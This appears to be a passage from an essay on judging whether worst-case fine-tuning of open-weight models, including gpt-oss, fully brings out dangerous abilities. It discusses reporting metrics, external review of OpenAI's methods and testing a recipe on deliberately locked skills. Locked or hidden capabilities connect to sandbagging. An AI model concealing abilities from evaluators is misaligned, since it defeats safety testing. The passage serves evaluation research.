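If a developer published only one of these, the share of groups with a success would be the most useful. It combines the effects of group size, task difficulty and the model's starting ability, and it distinguishes a model that had many successes but did not learn from them from one that never had any. The number of runs matters because take-off depends partly on luck. If a recipe works half the time, a single run will stay flat half the time, but five in a row will do so only 3% of the time.

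Wallace and colleagues describe their method only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold training data, but a weak one for withholding the share of silent groups, from which an attacker would learn very little. Outside review can partly make up for the missing details. OpenAI showed unpublished details of the data and methods to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* does not mention whether the reviewers saw group sizes or reward scaling.

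Developers could also test the training recipe. They could lock a harmless skill in a copy of the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and adjust the lock until the skill appears in a known share of attempts. They would then train the copy with the same recipe. Suppose the recipe recovers the skill when it initially appears in 1% of attempts, but not when it appears in 0.1%. A lack of improvement on the dangerous task would then be evidence only against abilities that appear in about 1% of attempts or more. Even that estimate would be optimistic, since a locked skill is probably easier to recover than a natural one.
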